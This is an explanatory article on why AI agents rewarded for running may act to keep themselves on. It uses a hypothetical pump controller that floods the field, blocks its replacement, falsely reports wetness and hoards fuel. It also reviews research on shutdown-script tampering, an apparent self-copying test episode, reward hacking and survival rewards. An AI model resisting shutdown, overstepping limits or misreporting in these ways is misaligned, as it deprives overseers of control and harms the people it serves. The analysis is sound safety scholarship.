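# AI systems that change their surroundings to keep themselves running

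## The difference between keeping running and doing the job

A machine can do its job only while it is on. If its training or goals favour staying on, it may take steps to stay on that don't help it do the job. Some of those steps change its surroundings. For example, it may disable its off switch, obstruct a successor, or create more of the problem its owners bought it to solve. Researchers discuss this under headings that include self-preservation, side effects and corrigibility (an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or switch it off), but they have not agreed on a name for the whole subject.

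### Agents, rewards and goals

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The agent is whatever chooses the actions. The environment is everything those actions can affect, including the switch that turns the agent off. At each step the agent observes something about the environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is just a number calculated from what happened by a rule the designers chose. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each situation. Training searches for a policy that collects a high total reward.

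Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, since each period of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period from now and so on, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three periods from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. A terminal state ends the sum because the agent can no longer act or collect reward. Being off is a terminal state for an agent that nobody plans to restart. It has no built-in penalty, so it lowers the total only if the discounted rewards the agent misses would have added up to more than zero.

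An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Here, an agent pursues an outcome if its actions tend to bring that outcome about and adapt when circumstances change, whether or not it has an inner life.

### A controller that drains a field

Suppose a controller runs the pumps that drain a farmer's low, flood-prone field, and also works the sluice gate on the ditch alongside. It is meant to keep the field dry. The engineer who trained it had no good way to measure how wet the soil was, so the controller gets a reward of 1 for every hour it is running. The farmer switches the controller off when the pumps have stood idle for a day.

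In a wet month nobody would notice a problem, because the field needs draining whenever the controller runs. When the field is dry, the controller keeps pumping because it would be switched off if the pumps were idle. This wastes electricity, although the field stays dry.

The farmer sees the bill and buys a better controller, which can take over only when the old one releases the control line. The old one never releases it, so now the job itself is done worse, because the field would drain faster under the new controller.

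So the farmer gives up on the replacement and walks out each morning to switch the controller off by hand if the field is dry. Pumping on dry soil no longer helps the controller stay on, but opening the sluice gate at night does, because the field is then wet when the farmer checks it. If draining the field takes 200 hours, a controller that drains it and stops earns a little over 200. One that keeps letting the water back in earns 2,400 over a 100-day season, and the field is never dry for long.

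Each of these policies collects more reward than the policy that does the job, so none of this requires the controller to represent its own end as something to fear.

The hourly reward is an example of what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls goal misspecification, in which designers state a goal in a way that allows for things they did not intend. The paper distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour later. A better reward might therefore not save the farmer. If the engineer had rewarded dryness but trained the controller only in wet months, when dryness and busy pumps go together, the controller might still have learned to keep the pumps busy.

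### Four sources of self-preservation

Self-preservation means behaviour that makes an agent's continued operation more likely. One source of it is a reward for staying on, which designers can create by accident, as the pump controller shows, or on purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that some operators may want to deploy a self-preserving AI. These operators might underestimate the risk, or judge that the profit or damage they seek is worth it. A few want superintelligent machines to replace humanity and would consider self-preservation desirable.

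Staying on can also be useful for some other goal. If the controller is rewarded for each hour the field is dry, it still has a reason to keep running, because it can't drain the field when it is off. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues more generally in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in the same article that people do not operate like this. Someone going to fetch a coffee, for example, does not first make sure that nobody can stop them.

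A model may also act to keep itself running because it imitates people. Language models learn by predicting text written by people, who generally want to go on living. Bengio and colleagues warn that a very capable agent with even "ordinary human self-preservation instincts" could be a serious danger. *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, an essay by chorrocks, emphasizes the influence of science fiction about computers that resist being switched off and the expectations of the researchers who design the tests. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* also points to patterns in the training data, and to the possibility that models are poor at following instructions. A model that ignores an order to shut down may therefore not be trying to preserve itself. Both the essay and the Futurism article offer interpretations without testing them.

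Finally, selection works on populations, not on single agents. Suppose a firm sells a thousand irrigation controllers with slightly different settings, and each winter it copies the settings of the ones that customers still use. Settings that leave a field just damp enough for the farmer to keep needing the machine will spread, and so will settings that make the machine a nuisance to remove. Fair Observer's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* argues that natural selection can produce behaviour in living things that looks purposeful, even if they have no wish to survive. Applying this to AI systems is so far an argument by analogy, though the conditions for selection (variation, copying, and people who keep some versions and drop others) are common in the software business.

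These sources predict different behaviour if we change the example so that a new dyke keeps the field permanently dry, or so that a better controller is ready to take over.

| Source | The field will stay dry for good | A better controller is ready | What should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying on | Stays on and, if it can, makes new work | Blocks the handover | Retraining without the hourly reward |
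| Usefulness for a dry field | Has no reason to stay on | Has a reason to hand over | Good evidence that the field will stay dry without it |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on how the message describes the shutdown | Depends on the wording, and on how far the scene resembles a familiar story | Different wording, or different training text |
| Selection | Repeats whatever kept earlier versions in use | Repeats the same habit, whether or not it helps now | Different choices by the people who decide which versions to keep |

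Real systems are harder to classify, and a single episode rarely shows why a system acted to keep itself running. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine matched the story to a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. (Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.) The transcripts show that Apollo's researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost". They then let it read an email which said that the company was abandoning that aim and explained how the model might copy itself. The episode is poor evidence that the model had survival as a final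 goal, since it could have copied itself to pursue the goal the researchers gave it, or could have been producing the likely next step in a story the prompt had begun.

Confusion between the sources also weakens some of the criticism. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals, relies too heavily on an analogy between AI and evolved organisms. That objection would be fair against a careless argument from selection, but the argument from usefulness does not involve evolution. It needs only an agent that plans and has a goal it can serve better while it is on. The article also claims that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. This claim is more relevant, but it depends on whether designers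 can build systems that way.

### From the homeostat to the "basic AI drives"

The idea of a machine that acts to keep itself going is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a central figure in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), finished the homeostat. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes it as a machine capable of adapting itself to its environment. Ashby built it from four connected units of surplus bomb-control equipment, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Its task was to hold all four magnets near their central positions. If a disturbance pushed a magnet too far out, a switch changed that unit's settings and kept changing them until the whole system was steady again.

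The magnets' positions stood for what Ashby called essential variables. The introduction to a reprint of his *Principles of the self-organizing system* also uses this term for the few quantities on which the machine depended. Body temperature is one such variable, since an animal dies if its temperature goes outside certain limits. Ashby was willing to call a system like the homeostat self-preserving, but it could neither predict nor prevent someone cutting its power. It also kept its balance by rewiring itself, whereas the pump controller keeps its place by altering the field.

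Steve Omohundro argued in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. He defined a drive as a "tendency which will be present unless specifically counteracted", which doesn't require an urge or feeling. Ashby built the homeostat to regulate itself, but Omohundro claimed that self-protection would appear in systems whose designers had never thought about it.

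### Staying on and staying alive

"Self-preservation" is a word for what organisms do, and it carries assumptions about living things. Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, argued against taking it literally in a 2026 article for The Conversation, which the Romanian news site Digi24 retold at length. He was referring to shutdown tests like those in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), in which some language models tamper with a shutdown script and carry on with their task.

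Marshall compares such a model with a rabbit that runs from a fox. Both behaviours help something continue, but the things that continue are different. Even when no fox is near, the rabbit breathes, digests, repairs tissue and fights infection, and these processes rebuild the structures that carry them out. For example, its gut lining absorbs food, which the rabbit uses to rebuild that lining every few days. Staying alive consists of this activity continuing, rather than being a separate result of it. An AI system runs on infrastructure that other people built and maintain, and its activity does not continually renew that infrastructure. Switching it off also differs from death, which ends an organism's activity irreversibly.

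Marshall also answers the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent. Marshall replies that selection probably favoured rabbits that run, but selection is a historical process, not an instruction to each rabbit to stay alive. Even if AI systems came under comparable selection, we still wouldn't know what continued operation means for a particular system. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but people don't see this as a survival instinct because they know its designers built in the behaviour.

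The argument shows that a system can stop its own shutdown without wanting to live. This does not make the behaviour less of a problem. The farmer's field gets just as wet whether or not the controller is anything like a rabbit, and Marshall himself says that resistance to shutdown can still be dangerous.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who studies how living systems are organised, argues in Quanta Magazine that a machine would need something like a body to care about its survival. Its parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, in a balance that could fail at any time. Today's language models lack this, since a chatbot doesn't fall apart when it produces the wrong words. The magazine concludes that survival can only be a core goal and that Hinton's argument about subgoals therefore fails. That follows only if self-preservation means caring about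 survival, rather than just acting to keep itself running. For the behaviour alone, Hinton's argument needs only the claim that an agent can't finish its task while it is off.

As an example of his kind of machine, Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade when it does not use them and which overheats when it does. Asked to take on a task, it might reply that tomorrow would be better. This robot would keep itself running by putting off work, whereas the pump controller does so by working when there is no need to.

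## What happens when an agent is rewarded for staying on

Rewarding the pump controller for each hour it ran was enough to make it flood a field it was meant to drain. The value of staying on depends only on the hourly reward and the discount factor, so we can calculate how large a reward the farmer would have to give the controller for stopping.

### The price of switching off

Suppose an agent receives 1 in every period, starting now, and stays on for ever. Call the discounted total V:

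V = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Everything after the first term is the same sum starting one period later, so it is worth γV today. That gives V = 1 + γV, and therefore

V = 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, staying on for ever is worth 100.

Now let the farmer offer a bonus B, which the controller collects when the field is dry and it switches itself off. Once the field is dry, the controller can take the bonus at once or run for another n hours first. If it waits, its total is

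(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿB = 100 + γⁿ(B − 100).

If B is more than 100, the last term is positive and shrinks with every hour of delay, so the controller does best by switching off immediately. If B is less than 100, the last term is negative and delay reduces the loss, so the controller does best by never switching off. No bonus will make it keep running for a reasonable time and then switch off.

The threshold rises with γ, which engineers often choose for other reasons. At γ = 0.999, the bonus has to be more than 1,000. If an engineer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the controller plans further ahead, but leaves the bonus at 150, a controller that used to finish the job will never finish it. No one-off bonus is large enough to make an agent finish if it doesn't discount and compares policies by their average reward per hour.

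Penalizing running time causes the opposite problem. At −1 per hour, staying on forever is worth −100 and being off is worth 0, so the controller prefers to be off at once, even though the field is still under water. A bonus for draining the field can change this, but only if it is more than 646. Draining takes 200 hours, over which the discounted penalties total about 87, and a bonus that arrives after 200 hours is discounted to 0.134 of its original value.

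Designers can reward an agent for staying on without distorting its choice of when to stop. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that the ranking of policies stays the same if designers give each state a number, called its potential, and at every step add γ (the discount factor) times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential. If being on has a potential of −100 and being off has a potential of 0, the rule at γ = 0.99 adds 1 for each hour the controller stays on and 100 when it switches off. The discounted total of these extra rewards is 100 whatever the controller does, so the rest of its reward determines when it stops.

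### When being off counts as zero

All these sums give the off state a value of 0 because no reward arrives there. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined how this value affects AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer program could generate. AIXI is a mathematical definition that no computer could run. It predicts its next observation with a weighted mixture of programs. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it never observes or acts again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense has the same value as entering a terminal state that gives a reward of 0 for ever.

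They then consider AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. Death has a value of exactly 0 for this agent. Their Theorem 7 shows that if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has a value above 0. Theorem 8 shows that if all rewards are negative, AIμ will take a certainly fatal action whenever one is available, because every alternative has a value below 0.

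Adding the same constant c to every reward can change how an agent's policies rank if the agent can stop running. If it runs forever, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking stays the same. But an agent that can stop collects the extra c only while it is running. A policy that keeps it running for n periods gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so a positive c favours policies that last longer and a negative c favours policies that end sooner.

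For example, subtracting 2 from the pump controller's hourly reward turns 1 into −1, and the controller goes from never stopping to quitting at once. The engineer can undo this by also charging 2 for every hour the controller is off. Staying on is then worth −100 and being off is worth −200, so the gap is 100 again. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards acts as a setting for self-preservation. With the usual range of 0 to 1, death is the worst thing that can happen to the agent. (They also suggest using negative rewards on purpose, as a safety device.)

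Theorem 7 covers only certain death, but the same arithmetic leads agents to avoid the risk of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. If the reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent gives up a reward twice as large to keep going.

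Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless doubt that the missing probability has to mean death. It could also mean that some of the agent's hypotheses make no prediction about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a chance of dying. They explore an alternative in which the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst possible continuation. In the two-action example the lowest reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, and the risky action becomes the better choice. If the lowest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give the same values.

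The dispute doesn't affect the pump controller, which has a real switch and receives no reward once it is off. But it weakens any claim that AIXI inherently avoids death, because whether it does depends on how we interpret the missing probability.

Martin and colleagues also studied an agent that has to learn whether its world is dangerous. Suppose it starts by considering two worlds equally likely, one where each step has a 0.1 chance of killing it and one that is safe but otherwise identical. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 1 to 194, even if the dangerous world is the real one. Only the agent's death could raise these odds, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI. On the path it actually takes, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero, whatever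 the true chance is.

This growing confidence does not extend to actions the agent has never tried. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. Because it never jumps, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe, and it can go on expecting the fall to kill it. A learner like this could become careless about dangers it has survived but remain wary of new ones. Most trained systems are different, since engineers run them through many episodes and the systems learn from the failed ones too.

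### Why designers reward running at all

Designers reward survival because a system has to be running to fill its role. A simulated robot that has fallen over can't walk, so it seems sensible to reward it for every moment it stays upright. Frequent rewards also speed up learning. A robot that falls within a second learns little from a reward at the end of the course, but it can learn from a small reward at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes this as a common practice and shows how badly it can go wrong.

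Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give an example with three states in the extended version of their paper, posted in 2025. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there, or move on to the final goal, where the reward is a large number M, and then return to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving on. That average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

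If ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a round trip lasts 17 steps on average. The agent spends 15 of them in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the final goal, and earns 19 in total, or about 1.12 per step.

If the agent's reward function gives p at the instrumental goal instead of −1, an agent that stays there gets p per step, while one that keeps going round gets (p + 20)/17. Staying yields more once p is above 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the final goal, and the agent then never leaves. By the designers' measure it gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment. If the final goal is harder to reach again, a smaller error in the reward function is enough. With ε = 1/100, the threshold drops to about 0.2.

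Marklund and colleagues generalise this to reward functions that mix up reward and value, where value means the later reward expected from a state. They give the true reward a weight of 1 − β and value a weight of β. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With β = 0.1, their proof requires ε below 1/30 and M above 900, although less extreme numbers may be enough.

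This mixing can happen even if nobody intends to reward a means. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People judge a clip partly by what it will lead to, but a standard method assumes they judge it only by the rewards inside it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream might enjoy vegetables, or might dislike them and want to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by the value of the state each step leads to, the method learns value instead of reward. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this produces the worst outcome for any M above about 1.08. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

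According to the paper, two features of an environment make this kind of mistake harmful. Some high-reward states can't be visited often, and some states that lead to high reward give below-average reward themselves but are easy to revisit. A job that ends with the machine being off fits this description well, because the machine can finish only once but can keep taking steps towards finishing indefinitely. The paper adds that if people want an agent to shut down, a learned reward may also reward steps towards shutting down, and the agent could then stay on to keep repeating those steps. It would be treating its continued operation as a final goal, although its trainers wanted the opposite.

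Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI therapist's reward function rewards short periods of resistance, the therapist loses future reward when it cures a patient, because cured patients stop coming. It could therefore keep asking for one minute indefinitely. Its provider would probably notice and correct this, but the therapist might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

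The therapist is hypothetical, and Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. The result shows that a small error can ruin the outcome, but not how often real reward functions contain such an error in the dangerous kind of environment.

### A reward for survival and nothing else

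For some researchers survival is the whole task. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, looked for a principled reward for artificial agents that have to stay alive as animals do, because earlier studies had mostly relied on hand-written rewards that did not guarantee survival. The probability of surviving many periods is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Yoshida therefore sets the reward in each period to

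rₜ = log P(alive at t + 1, given the state at t).

Maximising the expected sum of these rewards raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole stretch.

Yoshida tested this in a simulated world of nine squares containing food and poison. The agent's battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 when it ate the food. Its chance of surviving a step was highest with the battery at 60 and fell if the level went above or below that. Eating the poison halved that chance. The agent did not know in advance which object was which. Agents that chose actions at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agent lived longer as training went on. It kept its battery near 60 and typically ate no poison.

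The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so this agent never received a positive reward. Theorem 8, by which negative rewards make an agent seek death, doesn't apply here because it assumes a fatal action that carries no penalty. Yoshida's reward penalizes danger in advance. The penalty is 0 with the battery at 60 and no poison, and 0.4 with the battery at 40. A bite of poison adds 0.69. The penalty grows without limit as death becomes certain. So to tell whether an agent will protect itself, we have to compare what it gets by living with what it gets by dying, rather than look only at the sign of its rewards.

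Yoshida's reward doesn't include any task besides survival. This isn't a problem in the nine-square world, where surviving is the agent's whole task. A pump controller with the same reward would learn to make the farmer less likely to reach the switch, and would drain the field only as far as doing so helped it stay on.

### Survival rewards in trained systems

Researchers ran into these effects in simulators and video games long before much of this theory existed. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal. The cyclist learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. The potentials that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a year later remove the incentive to circle, because moving away from the goal then subtracts as much reward as moving closer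 added.

In a 2018 study, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung, where it could keep collecting that reward.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. The program analysed recordings of a person playing a Nintendo game to find values in the console's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that raised them. It stacked the Tetris pieces badly, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. Murphy had not written a reward for survival.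 The program paused because it found no button presses that gave better values than leaving the game frozen. Removing the pause button would have prevented this, but the objective would still have ranked a frozen game above a lost one.

Designers reward survival most openly in simulated walking. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The standard version rewards speed, adds a bonus of 1 for each time step the robot stays up, and ends the episode when it falls. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed by accident how well an agent can do in this task with a survival reward.

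In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that the expert made a given move. The agent gets more reward when D is higher for its own moves. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward, and each one affects the agent's incentive to prolong or end the episode.

| Reward per step | Sign | Reward at D = 0.5 | Effect on the agent |
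|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | 0.69 | Keeps the episode going |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 | Ends the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Often ends the episode early at the start of training, when the discriminator easily spots its moves |

Kostrikov and colleagues ran the first formula on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every move. The agent had no information about the expert and got 0.69 per step whatever it did, so it was rewarded only for surviving. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A hopper that stood still for the 1,000 steps of a standard episode would get about the same score from the bonus alone. Some of the apparent success of imitation learning on such tasks may therefore have come from the formula rather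 than the expert.

The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to match them. A three-state example in the paper shows why. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. If the agent goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing, the step back earns nothing, but the agent is rewarded a second time for moving from 1 to 2. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44.

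In Hopper, an episode ends early only when the robot fails, so a reward for lasting longer helps it do its job. The robot arm's episode ends when it succeeds, so the same reward works against its job. The pump controller has the same problem as the arm, because it should switch off when the field is dry. The reward can also fail in a game that ends only when the agent loses, such as Tetris, if the agent can keep the game going without playing.

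Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the bias by no longer assuming that the state after the end of an episode is worth 0. They marked this state with an extra input and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from both the expert's and the agent's episodes. Reaching the end then raises the agent's total reward if the experts finish quickly and lowers it if they keep going. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. In the pump controller example, the method learns the right switch-off bonus from examples, so the engineer doesn't have to calculate it.

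Some systems behave as if they had a survival reward even though nobody gave them one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out during training. In data from Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The agents often still hopped well, and in many cases they did better than the policy that had produced the data and stayed up longer. With the reversed rewards, an agent learning by ordinary trial and error would score better by falling over at once. The researchers found similar effects with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

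Li and colleagues start their explanation with pessimism, the precaution of assuming that unfamiliar actions turn out badly. An offline algorithm takes this precaution because it can't check what happens outside its data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm roughly maximises its given reward under the constraint that the agent never leaves the situations covered by the data. They call this a survival instinct, so "survival" here means staying within the data, not staying switched on.

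Staying on and doing the intended task can coincide because of how people record data. In Li and colleagues' illustration, an agent in a small maze has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The algorithm gave the lowest value to recordings that ended early, so it learned to go to the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while an agent that directly copied the recorded moves failed.

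These agents did what their designers wanted, so there was nothing to fix. Li and colleagues recommend also training an algorithm with wrong rewards to find out how much of its score comes from the data. They also warn that a dataset's bias may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. Suppose the engineer trained the pump controller on logs that ended whenever a farmer switched a machine off, and rewarded it only for dry soil. A pessimistic algorithm could treat being switched off as leading to a situation missing from the data, and the controller would avoid it even though it had never been rewarded for running.

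## How such an agent changes its surroundings

We calculated the hourly reward as if the pump controller would run until it switched itself off. But a storm, an empty fuel tank or the farmer could stop it sooner. When we include these risks, we can calculate how much reward the controller would give up to make its surroundings safer for itself.

### What a lower risk of shutdown is worth

Let h be the shutdown hazard, the probability that something switches the agent off in a given period. An agent that earns 1 per period gets 1 now and reaches the next period with probability 1 − h. The value of being on is therefore

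V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With γ = 0.99, V is 100 if there is no hazard, about 50.3 if h = 0.01, and about 16.8 if h = 0.05. The agent would therefore give up as many as 33 periods of reward to cut the hazard from 5% to 1%. The work is worth doing if it takes at most 17 periods, assuming the agent earns nothing and the hazard stays at 5% until the work is done.

Dodging the switch avoids the 5% hazard for only one period, so it is worth much less, γhV or about 0.83. The agent has to dodge again every period, while a locked gate or a flooded field keeps working. So an agent might put a lot of effort into changing its environment, even if hiding from the farmer is easier.

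The gains also grow as the hazard shrinks. Going from 5% to 4% is worth about 3.4, while going from 1% to zero is worth about 50. An agent that has made itself fairly safe therefore has more reason to keep reducing the hazard, as long as it doesn't have to give up too much for the next improvement.

How much an agent gains from safer surroundings depends on how much it values later rewards. Cutting the hazard from 5% to 1% raises V by only 2.3 at γ = 0.9, but by 71 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the present reward, so safer surroundings leave V at 1.

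A bonus for switching off can also stop working once the agent can change its surroundings. At a hazard of 5%, a bonus of 20 makes the controller stop, because continuing to run is worth only 16.8. But if it can lower the hazard to 1% by giving up less than 30 in reward, it does better to do so and keep running.

### Storms, fuel, the farmer and the work

The hazard has several causes. The agent can work on each of them, and removing one makes it more worthwhile to remove the others. Suppose that in each hour there is a 1% chance that a storm wrecks the controller, a 1% chance that the fuel runs out, and a 3% chance that the farmer switches it off, and that these never happen together. Securing the fuel is worth about 3.4 while the other two risks remain, but 16.7 if the controller has already stopped the farmer's visits.

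The controller could guard against storms by piling earth around the pump house or sending floodwater onto a neighbour's land. It could secure its fuel by ordering more than it needs, which might leave none for the farmer's tractor. To influence the farmer, it could report that a dry field is wet, or make the pumps so complicated to restart that switching them off seems risky. It can already use the sluice gate to keep up demand for its work.

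Some of these changes are good for the field. If a storm would have destroyed the pumps in a wet week, the earth bank helps the controller do its job, but stopping the farmer from switching off idle pumps doesn't help. A change helps only if the hazard it prevents would have struck while there was still work to do, yet an hourly reward is the same in both cases.

### Keeping the world predictable

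Researchers have built agents whose only reward comes from keeping their surroundings orderly. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) noted that people build homes and supply them with water and power to protect themselves from heat, cold and storms. They asked whether a similar motive could teach an agent useful behaviour without a reward for any particular task. They called their method surprise-minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL).

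A SMiRL agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has seen so far in the current episode. When it reaches a new state sₜ, its reward is

rₜ = log p(sₜ),

where p(sₜ) is the probability that the model gave this state beforehand. A state with a probability of 0.5 costs the agent 0.69, while one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The agent then updates the model. Its policy takes the model's current settings as an input, so it can learn to accept some surprises now if they lead to a more familiar future. Yoshida's survival reward has the same form, but uses the probability of staying alive where SMiRL uses the probability of the state.

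The reward only produces interesting behaviour in what Berseth and colleagues call unstable environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. Tetris is one, because the pieces keep falling and the board fills up. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, which matched an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained with a penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty instead made ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. (With a pause button, the SMiRL agent might have frozen the game, as Murphy's program did.)

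In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chased the agent but could not enter a room on the far side. The doors to this room moved between episodes, so searching for them exposed the agent to surprise. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for exploration, the agent learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later.

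These agents mostly moved themselves to safety or reacted to disturbances. The closest tested example of changing the surroundings is Tetris, where the agent keeps its world orderly by clearing blocks. A robot that builds a shelter from the weather would be a clearer case, but the paper only has a drawing of one.

Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games, where little changes unless the player acts. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) used two small worlds to show that minimising surprise can lead an agent to act in one environment and do nothing in another. In the first, butterflies moved around at random, and the surprise-minimising agent caught them because a map without butterflies is easier to predict. In the second, a maze with a goal, the agent stood still.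 Researchers call this the dark room problem, after the idea that an agent minimising surprise would stay in a dark room for ever. An agent rewarded for surprise reached the goal of the maze but avoided the butterflies.

Hugessen and colleagues then added an algorithm that chose, before each episode, whether to reward or penalize the agent for surprise. The algorithm learned to prefer whichever option made the variety of the agent's states differ most from that of an agent acting at random. The resulting agent looked for surprise in the maze and avoided it in Tetris. On a large map with few butterflies, it caught more than half of them. But when butterflies were very common, it avoided them, because even a random agent caught many and avoiding them made a bigger difference. The algorithm favored the option that gave the agent the most control over the variety of its states, which was not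 always the option that suited the task.

The pump controller would have the same problem with a SMiRL reward. A field that is always flooded is as predictable as one that is always dry, so the controller would get the same reward for maintaining either. The farmer's irregular visits would also be surprising, and the controller could increase its reward by preventing them.

### Agents that need supplies

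Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its internal condition, such as its energy level, close to a set value. The theory comes from research on animals. An animal's drive, such as hunger, measures how far its body is from this set value. If dₜ is the drive at time t, the reward for a step is the reduction in drive, dₜ − dₜ₊₁. If the set value for a battery is 60 and the drive is the distance from it, charging the battery from 40 to 45 earns a reward of 5.

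The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin, who proposed this version, showed that an agent maximising its discounted rewards is also minimising its discounted future drives. Adding up the rewards gives

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The agent can't change its present drive d₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. It gains by making sure it can recharge tomorrow, but not by charging the battery above 60.

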